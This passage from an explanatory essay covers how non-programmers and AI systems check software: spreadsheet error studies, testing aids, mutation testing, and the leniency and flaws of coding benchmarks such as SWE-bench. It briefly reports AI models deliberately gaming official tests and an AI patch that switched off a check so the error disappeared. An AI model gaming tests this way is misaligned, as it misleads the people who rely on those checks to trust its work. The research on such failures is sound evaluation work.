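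Both positions are plausible for the tasks they address. The statement of Fermat's theorem is far shorter than its proof, and the specification for factoring is far shorter than the search for the factors. The discount program can't be specified so briefly, because much of it consists of the shop's own rules. Miranda goes further and suggests that most of what people care about, including love, could in principle be expressed mathematically. Even if he is right, the mathematical statement might not be short or easy to check.

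Lahiri proposes a middle way, in which clients specify only as much as the work requires. A few examples can settle the likeliest misunderstandings, and full formal specifications can wait for software where mistakes are costly. In an experiment on real bugs in large Java projects, partial specifications, written by language models as conditions on the programs' outputs, caught one bug in eight. A system called 3DGen turned the published descriptions of 20 network data formats into full formal specifications, from which software generated provably correct programs. Engineers had already agreed on those formats and described them in detail. The shop owner would have to supply that detail herself, and for the date form someone had to realise that an impossible date and an impossibly large number might need different answers.

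## How well people without the skill write and read checks

The shop owner knows enough about her shop to test the discount program well if she thinks of the right orders to try. Researchers have studied how often people like her manage this, and they have studied spreadsheet users the longest. Anyone who types formulas into a spreadsheet is writing a small program, usually without training in how to test it.

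Panko's *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) combines 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, working alone, built spreadsheets. On average, they got 3.9 percent of the cells wrong. At that rate, a result that depends on 25 formulas has a 63 percent chance of including at least one wrong formula. Auditors and other inspectors who spent days on each of 85 spreadsheets in real use found errors in 94 percent, although some companies may have sent in the ones they were already worried about.

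Professional programmers are not much more accurate. In four large collections of industrial data, their error rate was between 1.9 and 3.7 percent of lines. But software projects spend about a third of their effort finding and correcting errors after the code is written, while people who build spreadsheets rarely test them systematically.

People without the skill may see no reason to write checks. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2008) describes an experiment in which 35 business students worked alone on a two-year income forecast for a company that sells slow cookers. On average, they estimated an 18 percent chance that they had made an error, but 86 percent of them had made one. Another 45 students worked in groups of three. The groups expected errors in 13 percent of cases and made them in 27 percent, so they were still overconfident but much less likely to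 make an error.

In a second experiment, Panko told 28 students beforehand what share of earlier students had got the same two tasks wrong. Seven of them got both spreadsheets right, compared with two of 27 students who weren't warned. The difference is only just significant, and three quarters of the warned students still made errors.

Many of the errors were omissions. One task was to price a wall built by a crew of two, working three eight-hour days at $10 an hour each. The wages come to $480, but someone who forgets that there are two workers gets $240, which looks just as plausible. In an earlier experiment with this task, omissions made up 53 percent of all errors, partly because the wording made the details easy to miss. Testing the spreadsheet against a hand calculation might not help, since someone who forgot the second worker in the spreadsheet would probably forget him again by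 hand.

### Showing people what they have not tested

From the late 1990s, Margaret Burnett, Gregg Rothermel and others, mostly at Oregon State University, built "What You See Is What You Test", a testing aid for spreadsheet users who know nothing about testing. *Software Engineering for End-User Programmers* (Cook, Prabhakararao and colleagues, 2004) describes how it works. Every cell with a formula starts with a red border. When the user sees a value she knows is right, she ticks it. The system then works out which links between formulas contributed to that value, and the borders turn from red through purple to blue as she tests more links.

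*Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology* (Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of an office ordering pens and paper clips. One cell shows whether the order is within the budget. If the user ticks it for an affordable order, its border turns only partly blue, because she hasn't yet tried the part of the formula that deals with orders over the budget. She can see from the colour that some kind of order is still untested, even if she doesn't know that formulas have such parts.

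In two controlled experiments that Cook and colleagues summarise, people with the aid covered more of the spreadsheet and ran fewer redundant tests than people without it. *Comprehensive review for common types of errors using spreadsheets* (2019) reports that people without the aid often tested the same link several times, which adds effort without catching anything new. The gain in coverage is not very surprising, since the colours display coverage. People with the aid also made more correct changes when modifying a spreadsheet, and their confidence better matched the quality of their work. Nearly all the group's studies used business students in their second or third year.

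*Harnessing Curiosity to Increase Correctness in End-User Programming*, by Wilson, Burnett and colleagues, reports that even with the colours, users who had done a certain amount of testing sometimes found it hard to think of values that would reach the remaining links. The researchers added a button called "Help Me Test", which searched for such values and found them within four seconds about 90 percent of the time. In a small study listed in Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering*, six people with the button did much better at modifying a spreadsheet than six without it. Those with the button tried their own values first and used it when they ran out of ideas.

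The group also had people write simple specifications, which were ranges that a cell's value must stay within. In a weekly payroll, the user might enter 0 to 8 hours for each of the five working days and 0 to 40 for the total. The system calculates its own range for the total from the formula. If the formula counts Tuesday twice, that range becomes 0 to 48, and the system circles the mismatch in red.

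Few people would think of entering such ranges unprompted, so Wilson and colleagues had the computer suggest some, which were usually bad by design. It might propose that an employee works between −1 and 0 hours on Monday, which anyone who has had a job can correct. In one experiment, people given correct ranges by the researchers fixed significantly more bugs than people without any. In a follow-up, participants chose to enter their own ranges, and Cook and colleagues report that they did so quite accurately.

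None of this would have caught the missing worker in the price of the wall. The aid can point to formulas the user has not tested, but it cannot detect ones she never wrote. If she never made a cell for the size of the crew, no border stays red.

### Judging examples instead of code

People kept their old checking habits when language models began to write formulas for them. GridBook was an experimental spreadsheet in which users described a calculation in ordinary words and saw the formula and its result. Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *What Is It Like to Program with Artificial Intelligence?*, report that participants mostly judged the formula by eyeballing the result, and seldom read the formula or tested it thoroughly.

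TiCoder's questions about concrete cases were an attempt to give people something better to look at. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, give the details of its user study. Most of the participants were doctoral students, and all could program. Each participant did three short tasks, and in each task had to pick the one correct program out of five or say that none was correct. They could read and run the programs throughout. What varied was the help they got:

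| Help before choosing | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Confirming or rejecting two proposed tests | 84% |
| Supplying the right output for two proposed inputs | 64% |

Only the gain from confirming or rejecting tests is statistically significant. Every wrong answer about a test made the system throw out the correct program.

One test shows why confirming an answer may be easier than supplying it. The task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer agreed with it. Half of those who had to fill in the answer themselves wrote 3, presumably because they noticed the gap in the middle and forgot about the beginning.

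This result is less reassuring than it looks, because some people might also have accepted 3 if the system had proposed it, as Fakhoury and colleagues point out. On another task the proposed answers were wrong and everyone rejected them, but one of those tests checked whether "Hello_world" consists only of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, and a capital H is easier to notice than a missing zero.

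The researchers had also chosen the tests beforehand, keeping only those that caught one or two of the faulty programs. Participants without this help had to find such tests themselves. On one task, two of the three people who chose wrongly without help had written their own tests, but neither had found one that exposed the fault, though both had at least three years of Python experience.

The spreadsheet studies and TiCoder both suggest that people who know the subject are fairly good at saying whether a particular answer is right, but much worse at thinking of the case that would reveal a mistake. A computer can find some of those cases for them. If it showed the shop owner an order of exactly €100 with no discount, she would very likely object, although she might never have tried that order herself. Applying these results to her is an extrapolation, since the spreadsheet participants were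 mainly students, TiCoder's were all programmers, and none of them had commissioned the work they were judging, as she has.

### Non-programmers who build software with AI

Many more people are now in the owner's position. They describe a program to an AI system, run what it produces and report what is wrong, a practice known as vibe coding. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who do this: 54 with no programming background, 54 novices and 54 professionals.

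The three groups were about equally aware that AI-written code can look right and behave wrongly. They also gave similar answers on whether they test carefully, just run the code once to see if it works, and define tests before or while prompting. They differed mostly in what they did after something went wrong. Non-programmers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI again instead of debugging, and more likely to give up because they could not understand the code. About 45 percent of professionals said they always check code before using it, and the only people who said they never do were non-programmers.

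Fawzy and colleagues' survey doesn't quite establish their conclusion that people without experience can't evaluate the code, because they asked people what they do and did not examine any of their tests. A non-programmer and a professional may both say they define tests in advance but mean very different things by it. Once the researchers controlled for how much people used AI and how much they programmed without it, which group people belonged to no longer predicted how they checked. People who programmed more without AI checked more often, which suggests that practice matters more than job title.

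Other accounts report worse checking habits. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 blog posts, forum threads and similar sources, found that skipping tests and leaving the checking to the AI were both widespread. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) mentions an earlier study of livestreamed sessions in which one user pasted 31 error messages in a row back into the AI. The user could easily see that the program failed, since an error message is about the easiest outcome check there is, but getting a program to pass is slow for someone who can only report the failure and wait for another attempt.

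*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) also reports a success. A user wrote a specification in Romanian for an app to manage school trips, had the AI build it, tested it and got its bugs corrected. The study takes this as proof that non-programmers can get the apps they need without expert help. One case can show that this is possible for somebody, but not how often it works or what faults remained that she did not think to look for. This user had also already made more than 20 other things in an AI course and knew the problem from her own workplace.

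She wrote her specification first, which may not suit everyone. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a study of AI spreadsheet assistants that propose a plan before they start, cites earlier research in which people who program for their own purposes tended to discover their requirements while building. The shop owner might not notice that "a further 5 percent" has two meanings until she sees €102.60 on the till. An early version to try out may help her more than another hour spent on the specification.

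### Reading and writing formal specifications

A formal specification removes such double meanings, but only for someone who can read it. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested this with linear temporal logic, a notation for how a system must behave over time. The notation adds a few operators to ordinary logic, such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Engineers use it to specify what software and, increasingly, robots should do. The study began after two of the researchers attended a talk where a roboticist explained the notation wrongly and nobody in the audience noticed.

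The participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas, mostly about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. All of them had some training. The students had attended lectures and done exercises on the notation, and most of the researchers worked in formal methods, the field that uses it.

| Participants | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
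|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common writing mistake was leaving out "always". On its own, the formula "Red" only requires the red light to be on at the first moment. The omission is natural because a rule in English such as "the door is locked" usually applies until further notice. When reading, people had trouble with "until". The formula "Red until Green" requires the green light to come on eventually, but a person told to wait until the bus comes has no guarantee that it will. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 got this wrong.

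The students could check that a formula was grammatical but were not supposed to use software that would show its meaning, so people with their usual tools might do better. The study included no untrained people, who would presumably do worse. AI agents often failed to specify repairs that they had made correctly, so they are not an obvious substitute.

Eight of the answers, all about one formula, described a light that blinks forever. The formula requires only that whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next moment and on again at the one after. A panel whose red light never comes on therefore also satisfies it, just as an empty list satisfies a careless specification for sorting. Greenman and colleagues suspect that people would have avoided this mistake if the question had also asked for one sequence of lights that fits the formula and one that does not. Even without being able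 to read the formula, the shop owner could say whether a dark panel was what she had ordered.

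## Building a test suite and measuring what it can catch

Suppose the shop owner asks the freelancer to add a 10 percent discount for customers aged 65 or over. She tests the new version on a €50 order, which costs a 30-year-old €50 and an 80-year-old €45. Both prices are right, but they would also be right if the freelancer had written "over 65" instead of "65 or over", the same slip as with orders of exactly €100. Only a test with a customer aged 65 would show the mistake, because the price would be €50 instead of €45.

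Professional testers group the inputs that a program should treat alike, then test both sides of every border between groups. A non-expert can learn this rule quickly, but other faults take more knowledge to anticipate. A program might calculate a customer's age by subtracting the birth year from the current year. Someone born in December 1961 would then get the discount in January 2026, eleven months early, and the owner would notice only if she tested a birthday late in the year. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira and Vieira (2026) studied 86,726 samples of faulty AI-written code and found that such code often omits basic input checks. A tester who knows this will try leaving the age blank or entering an impossible one, such as 650.

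The owner can do without this knowledge when there are few enough possible inputs to try them all. If the program takes the age as a whole number, the owner can try every age from 0 to 120. But the price also depends on the loyalty card and the size of the order. For orders of up to €500, counted in cents, that makes about 12 million combinations. A computer could run them all, but it would need 12 million correct prices to compare the results with.

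### When nobody has the right answer

Testers call this the oracle problem. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, called programs "non-testable" if they have no oracle or if using their oracle takes an impractical amount of effort. Many scientific programs fit this description because people write them to find answers nobody knows yet. Lecture slides from COINSE, a software engineering research group, add the case of testers who misunderstand what the program should do, like the students who forgot the second worker when pricing a wall.

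Weyuker also pointed out that a tester can often tell an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. A crash is the most obvious sign of an error. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) describes tools that feed a program huge numbers of inputs and report any that make it crash or hang. These tools need no specification, but they usually miss errors such as a till charging the wrong price, because the program keeps running.

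Property-based testing checks something that must hold for every answer. DevelopSense, a website on software testing, gives the example of the cosine, which always lies between −1 and 1, so a program that answers 4.2 is wrong whatever the angle. The shop owner could require that no customer pays more than the listed prices, and a computer could then try thousands of random orders. She needs to know her shop well enough to choose a property that is true, and somebody has to put it into code. One plausible property, that a customer who buys more never pays less, is false under her own rules, because €99 of goods costs €99 and €100 of goods costs €90. A correct program would therefore fail that test. The test about listed prices would also miss the error in a program that never gave anyone a discount.

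Metamorphic testing checks whether the results of two runs relate to each other as they should. Suppose a florist uses a program to find the shortest delivery route, which she doesn't know herself. The program finds a route of 14 km. She marks a street as closed, runs the program again, and gets 13 km. Closing a street can't create a shorter route, so at least one of the answers is wrong. *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (2023), a paper on testing at Meta, notes that designing such relations demands less of a person than supplying the complete correct answers. The florist needs to know about streets rather than programming, but she can still choose a relation that doesn't always hold. If she required the trip back to be as long as the trip out, one-way streets would make a correct program fail. Both tests would also miss an error that added 1 km to every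 route.

Differential testing compares the program with another one that is supposed to do the same job, which is also how TiCoder finds cases to ask its users about. Weyuker suggested writing a second program for this purpose, perhaps a simpler and slower one. The shop owner could have a second AI system write a program from her rules, then have a computer compare the two programs on millions of orders. If they disagree about a customer of 65, she only has to decide who should get the discount, and doesn't need to know how programs fail. The method misses any mistake that both programs make in the same way.

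### How often separate programs make the same mistake

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-defence program without talking to each other. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed a preliminary test. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

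The specification requires each program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many of the faulty programs measured the circle that passes through all three points. If two points are 10 km apart and the third is 1 km to the side of their midpoint, the smallest circle that contains them has a radius of 5 km, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13 km.

When Ron and colleagues let programs vote in threes, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. That average makes voting look better than it is, because a single bad program accounted for more than half the failures, and two better ones could always outvote it. If two of the three programs had the wrong circle, the vote was wrong too. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure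 Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Voting among five programs raised the success rate from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. With programs from a single model, the gain was less than a third of what independent failures would have given. So an owner who wants a second program for comparison should get it from a different model.

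### Running the tests

Running tests can give unreliable results. Krafczyk and Schmid (2026), in *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard*, examined Defects4J, a widely used collection of 835 real faults from 17 Java projects, each with its project's tests. They had to exclude 180 of the faults, mostly because some test gave a different result when they ran it alone than when they ran it with the rest. One fault's tests gave consistent results for twelve rounds and a different result in the thirteenth.

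Such problems produce false rejects. In *Decided or Open?*, Nafis (2026) examined archived test results for AI-written patches that were exact copies of the developers' own fix, so they should have passed. The archive listed 33.5 percent of GPT-4's copies as failures, but only 2.5 percent of another model's. Anyone comparing the two models by these records would have underrated GPT-4 for reasons unrelated to its code.

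### Planting faults on purpose

Once the tests run reliably, the owner would like to know how good they are. An easy measure is coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. Coverage isn't very informative here because tests with customers aged 30 and 80 run every line of the age rule but still miss the mistake at 65.

Mutation testing measures more directly what the tests can catch. It starts from a program that passes all of them:

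1. Software makes many copies of the program and changes one small thing in each, for instance "65 or over" to "over 65".
2. It runs all the tests on every copy.
3. If at least one test fails, the tests have caught that planted fault. If all of them pass, they have missed it.
4. The score is the share of planted faults that the tests caught.

For the age discount, five planted faults might give this result:

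| Planted fault | Tests at 30 and 80 | With a test at 65 | With tests at 65 and 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount for "under 65" | caught | caught | caught |
| Adds 10 percent instead of taking it off | caught | caught | caught |
| No discount for anyone | caught | caught | caught |
| Discount for "over 65" | missed | caught | caught |
| Discount for "64 or over" | missed | missed | caught |
| Score | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

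The list of missed faults is more useful to the owner than the score. If someone turns the altered code into a question such as "Should a customer aged 64 get the discount?", the list leads her to test customers aged 64 and 65, even if she has never heard of boundary testing.

A score below 100 percent doesn't always mean the tests are weak. If the software changes "65 or over" to "over 64", the program still gives the same price at every whole-number age, so no test could catch the change. Someone who can read code usually has to identify these cases.

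A perfect score can also mislead. Suppose the discount should start at 65, but the freelancer's program gives it only to customers "over 65", and his test expects a customer of 65 to pay full price. His tests pass, and they flag a change to "65 or over" as an error, even though that change would correct the program. Mutation testing measures whether the tests detect changes to the code, but it doesn't check whether their expected answers are right. It also changes only existing code, so if he forgot to include the loyalty card rule, the score won't reveal the omission.

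### Tests that pass when a line disappears

Krafczyk and Schmid ran a similar experiment on the 655 usable faults in Defects4J. They deleted one statement at a time from each faulty program and checked whether all the tests then passed. For 69 faults, at least one such deletion made every test pass. In ten of these cases, the developers' own fix also consisted only of deletions. In the other 59 (9.0 percent of the 655), the deletion was very likely not a proper repair.

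One of them concerns a program whose help text shows the name of an option's value in angle brackets. The developers changed it to skip the brackets if the name was empty. Deleting the code that prints the name also makes the tests pass, because no test checks that a name appears when there is one.

The 9.0 percent figure measures how often this crude trick worked. Krafczyk and Schmid made no other kind of change, tried at most 300 statements per fault, and stopped after three hours, so the share of test suites that would accept some bad repair is probably higher. Experienced developers had also written these tests for their own projects, to protect the program against their own mistakes, not to judge thousands of random edits.

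### Different tests catch different faults

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) compared two ways of making such tests stricter. They took 877 patches that three AI tools had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified, the collection that the SWE-Proof study also used. All the patches had passed the collection's official check, which runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix.

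Running all the developers' tests showed that 68 of the patches were faulty. The team then used PatchDiff, their differential testing tool, which has a language model write tests that pass on either the developers' fix or the AI's patch and fail on the other. It flagged 260 patches, 215 of which had passed every developer test. The developer tests caught 23 faulty patches that PatchDiff had not flagged.

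One patch was for SymPy, a mathematics library. In a certain mode, SymPy failed to create ordinary points because it wrongly reported that they had imaginary coordinates. The AI's patch removed the error by switching off the check in that mode. PatchDiff produced a test that tried to create a point with an imaginary coordinate. The developers' version rejected the point, but the AI's version created it.

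Not every difference is a fault, though. The team judged 77 of the flagged patches by hand and found 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Often two programs differ on an input that the problem report doesn't mention, and the developers' version may handle that input as it does only by accident. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore warns against counting every difference as an error.

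The tool found the inputs that revealed differences in behaviour, which untrained people do badly, but somebody still had to say which behaviour was right. Researchers reading other people's projects usually couldn't tell. The shop owner might do better with her own program, since most of the differences would be about prices, which she sets. But PatchDiff had the developers' finished fix to compare with, and she would have only another program that might be wrong.

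### Tests written by the code's own author

Many people now ask the AI system that wrote a program to write its tests too. The tests may then repeat the program's mistakes, as a specification derived from the program can. If the program implements "from the age of 65" as "over 65", the tests may check for the same wrong price.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write programs for standard programming tasks, and kept only wrong programs whose faults were fairly hard to find. Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation, after the faulty code, caught about 14 percent of the faults, compared with 25 percent for tests it wrote in a new conversation from the task description alone. The models were mostly small or cheap, so stronger models might catch more in both conditions.

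Neither coverage nor the choice of inputs explains the gap. Both sets of tests ran nearly all of the code. In many cases, tests written from the description alone reached the faulty behaviour less frequently, but they were more likely to expect the right answer when they did. A language model produces each word from the text before it, and when it was shown the faulty code, that text included the mistake. Telling the model to reason step by step, or to check its tests afterwards, did not close the gap.

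A model can make this error even with code that somebody else wrote. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, gave 318 pieces of human-written Java code from Defects4J to 11 models. One piece had a function that should have treated two texts as equal if they contained the same letters, but it did so only if Java also stored them in the same way. A model that was shown this code wrote a test that passed only if the function treated "abc" and "abc" as unequal when Java stored them differently.

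When the models were given the faulty code, an average of 3.84 percent of their tests required the faulty behaviour, compared with 0.46 percent when they were given the corrected code. The share of tests that exposed the fault was 2.98 percent with the faulty code and 8.51 percent with the corrected code. The models that wrote the most useful tests from correct code also tended to be misled most by faulty code, perhaps because they follow code more closely.

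Zhao and colleagues found a partial remedy. They had the model describe what the code seemed meant to do, then write tests from that description without seeing the code. The average number of faulty pieces exposed rose from 45 to 73 of the 318. Leaving the code in view beside the description helped only slightly. The shop owner can do better, because her own rules already give her a description that doesn't come from the code.

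### What independent tests can find

AI-written tests can still catch errors that official tests miss. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 submissions by leading AI models that had passed the official tests of five programming benchmarks. An AI agent read each task and submission, listed the task's requirements, and wrote new tests for those the submission seemed to violate. It had to take the expected answers from the task rather than the submission, and a new test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it. Another agent then threw out tests that demanded more than the task did. Of the submissions, 1,545 (34.4 percent) failed at least one of the remaining tests. In some of these the model had deliberately gamed the official tests, but others contained ordinary mistakes.

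One submission was supposed to let a program write one list into another in reverse order. It worked as long as the lists were separate. If a user wrote the list 1, 2, 3 into itself in reverse, the program overwrote the 3 before reading it and produced 1, 2, 1. The official tests had used only separate lists.

Independent tests can also be too strict. Wu and colleagues describe a project that added tests to all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. For 53 of them, the team had to revise or remove new tests that required peculiarities of the developers' fix. Tests also accept more bad work when there is no reference solution. In another experiment that Wu and colleagues report, AI-written tests accepted 229 patches by one model, of which 50 failed held-out tests, and 176 by another, of which 58 failed.

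The shop owner has no reference solution for her till, but she can supply some of the right answers herself. She can give her rules, without the code, to a different model in a new conversation and ask for a list of test orders with an expected price for each. The list will probably include a customer who is exactly 65. If it gives that customer's price for a €50 order as €50, the owner can correct the price before anyone runs the test.

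## What a passed test suite does and does not show

Suppose the discount program gets every order on the shop owner's list right. How likely it is to be right for orders she didn't try depends partly on her tests and partly on how often attempts at such a task succeed.

Suppose 1,000 freelancers each write a program for the same task, and the tests pass every correct program and 5 percent of the wrong ones. If the task is easy, 800 of the programs may be correct. Those 800 pass, along with 10 of the 200 wrong ones, so about 99 percent of the passing programs are correct. If the task is so hard that only 10 freelancers get it right, those 10 pass, along with about 50 of the 990 wrong programs. About five out of six passing programs are then wrong, even though the tests are just as strict.

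For any task, let q be the share of submissions that are correct. The share that passes is q for the correct ones plus 0.05(1 − q) for the wrong ones, so the chance that work which passed is correct is

q / (q + 0.05(1 − q)).

| Share of submissions that are correct (q) | Correct programs that pass, per 1,000 | Wrong programs that pass, per 1,000 | Chance that a program that passed is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
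| 0.8 | 800 | 10 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 50 | 17% |

A pass is therefore weaker evidence on a harder task. Wu and colleagues cite an extreme case from Long and Rinard, who studied two early systems that repaired programs by trying huge numbers of edits. Wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When a system stopped at an early passing patch, letting it try more kinds of edits led to fewer correct repairs.

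The 5 percent is only an assumption, and real tests can be much more lenient. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches, written by 30 leading agents, that had passed the official tests. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8 percent. In one Django problem, the official tests tried only text passwords, so they accepted 25 patches that could not handle other kinds, such as whole numbers.

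The 19.8 percent is the share of passing patches that were wrong. The share of wrong patches that passed is a different figure, which we can estimate for the top-ranked agent. Its count of solved problems fell from 394 out of 500 to 311 under the stricter tests. If those tests were always right, and every patch that failed the official tests was wrong, the agent wrote 189 wrong patches, and 83 of them (44 percent) had passed the official tests. The estimate is rough because strict tests also make mistakes, but it is far above 5 percent.

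Harder tasks need stricter tests for a pass to mean as much as it does on easier tasks. Yu and colleagues found no sign that harder tasks have stricter tests. They could strengthen the tests about as often in a sample from SWE-bench Pro, which is much harder for the agents, as in SWE-bench Verified.

### Would the project accept the patch?

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how much passing these tests matters to maintainers, the people who run software projects and decide which changes go in. It recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Nearly all the patches had passed the official tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted at the time,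 and METR did not tell them which patches were written by AI.

The reviewers accepted only 68 percent of the human-written patches. METR treated this as a measure of how much reviewers disagree and divided every model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would be given a rate of 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have gone into the projects.

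Not all of the rejected patches were wrong. Some failed to solve the problem or broke other parts of the project, but the maintainers turned others down for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. The acceptance rate hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on quality.

METR lists several reasons for caution. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, so METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The study covers three of the benchmark's twelve projects. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and the gap may be quite different for the models of late 2026.

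*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides somewhat newer evidence from Cognition, the company behind Devin. Maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects and specified what they would require before accepting a solution. A patch scores zero if it misses any essential requirement. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8 percent on the whole set and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50 tasks. These scores can't be compared directly with METR's because Cognition set out to make the tasks difficult.

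One of the tasks shows what a maintainer can object to in code that works. The task was to add a function through which the program would send all its warnings. When a warning ran over several lines, Opus sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of what the program prints could not detect the difference. But if somebody later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of a longer warning will end up there.

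Human review is also imperfect. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the patches that projects had once accepted. Reviewers can also be biased. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey that asked respondents how willing they were to accept changes that had passed automatic checks. For changes that only reorganise code, 146 respondents were less willing when an AI had written them, and 21 were more willing. METR avoided this bias by hiding who wrote each patch, and it adjusted its results for ordinary disagreement, but a client who replaces her tests with a single reviewer has neither safeguard.

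### Good work that fails

The formula assumed that correct work always passes. When OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three engineers reviewed each problem to weed out unfair tests, but they missed many. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the 500 problems (27.6 percent), which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4 percent of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

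For 35.5 percent of the problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. One set of tests called a helper function named "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct patch that used any other name failed. For another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other faults that the developers had fixed at the same time.

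OpenAI looked only at problems that its model tended to fail, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82, or 16 percent, of the benchmark's 500 problems.

Many of a capable producer's failures are likely to come from tests that reject correct programs. Suppose the tests reject 30 percent of correct programs and pass 5 percent of wrong ones. If 800 of 1,000 programs are correct, the tests reject 240 correct programs and 190 wrong ones, so more than half of the rejected programs are correct. If only 200 are correct, the tests reject 60 correct programs and 760 wrong ones. A client therefore has more reason to suspect her own tests when the program that fails them comes from a good freelancer.

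Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two AI models read each problem in SWE-bench Verified and its tests, and judge whether a reasonable, correct patch could fail. They flagged the 23 percent of problems for which both models answered yes. On problems already known to have fair or unfair tests, this method caught 89 percent of the unfair tests and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the fair ones.

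One of the flagged problems is the Django date form from the SWE-Proof study, where the agent's specification looked incomplete because it didn't require the answer "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu blame the test, since the person who reported the problem asked only for the crash to stop. The problem report doesn't establish whether the specification or the test is at fault.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 patches that had failed them. The loosened tests still had to fail the original faulty code and pass the developers' fix. This time, 61 percent of the patches passed. Some of these are probably wrong in exactly the way the old tests checked for. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 percent of the patches that had failed those tests also passed.

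In METR's study, by contrast, maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, spread over 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample is small and comes from three projects, but this is the only one of these checks in which the software's maintainers judged the rejected patches. It is still unclear how much good work the benchmark rejects.

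In February OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew the advice in July 2026 after auditing the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review supervised by researchers found 27.4 percent, and a panel of engineers found 34.1 percent. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that are too lenient. For 9.4 percent of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests could pass incomplete work.

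By then the best models were passing 80.3 percent of the tasks. If 30 percent were broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests can explain some of these passes, and memorization may explain others, because the developers' solutions are public and models can learn them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required an option named "edit_only", and that name appeared in the model's reasoning, recalled from Django's release notes.

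### Holes that an ordinary user never finds

The tests so far cover what a well-meaning user might do. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, also tested what an attacker might do. They took 150 known security holes, removed the code around each one, and asked six AI agents to rewrite it. They made three tasks from each hole, ranging from filling in a function to rebuilding a large part of the program. The instructions described what the code should do but did not mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked, and others ran the attack that the original hole had allowed.

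Between 73.6 and 91.3 percent of the programs worked, depending on the agent. The most secure agent, Claude Fable 5, produced a program that both worked and withstood the attack in 25.1 percent of tasks.

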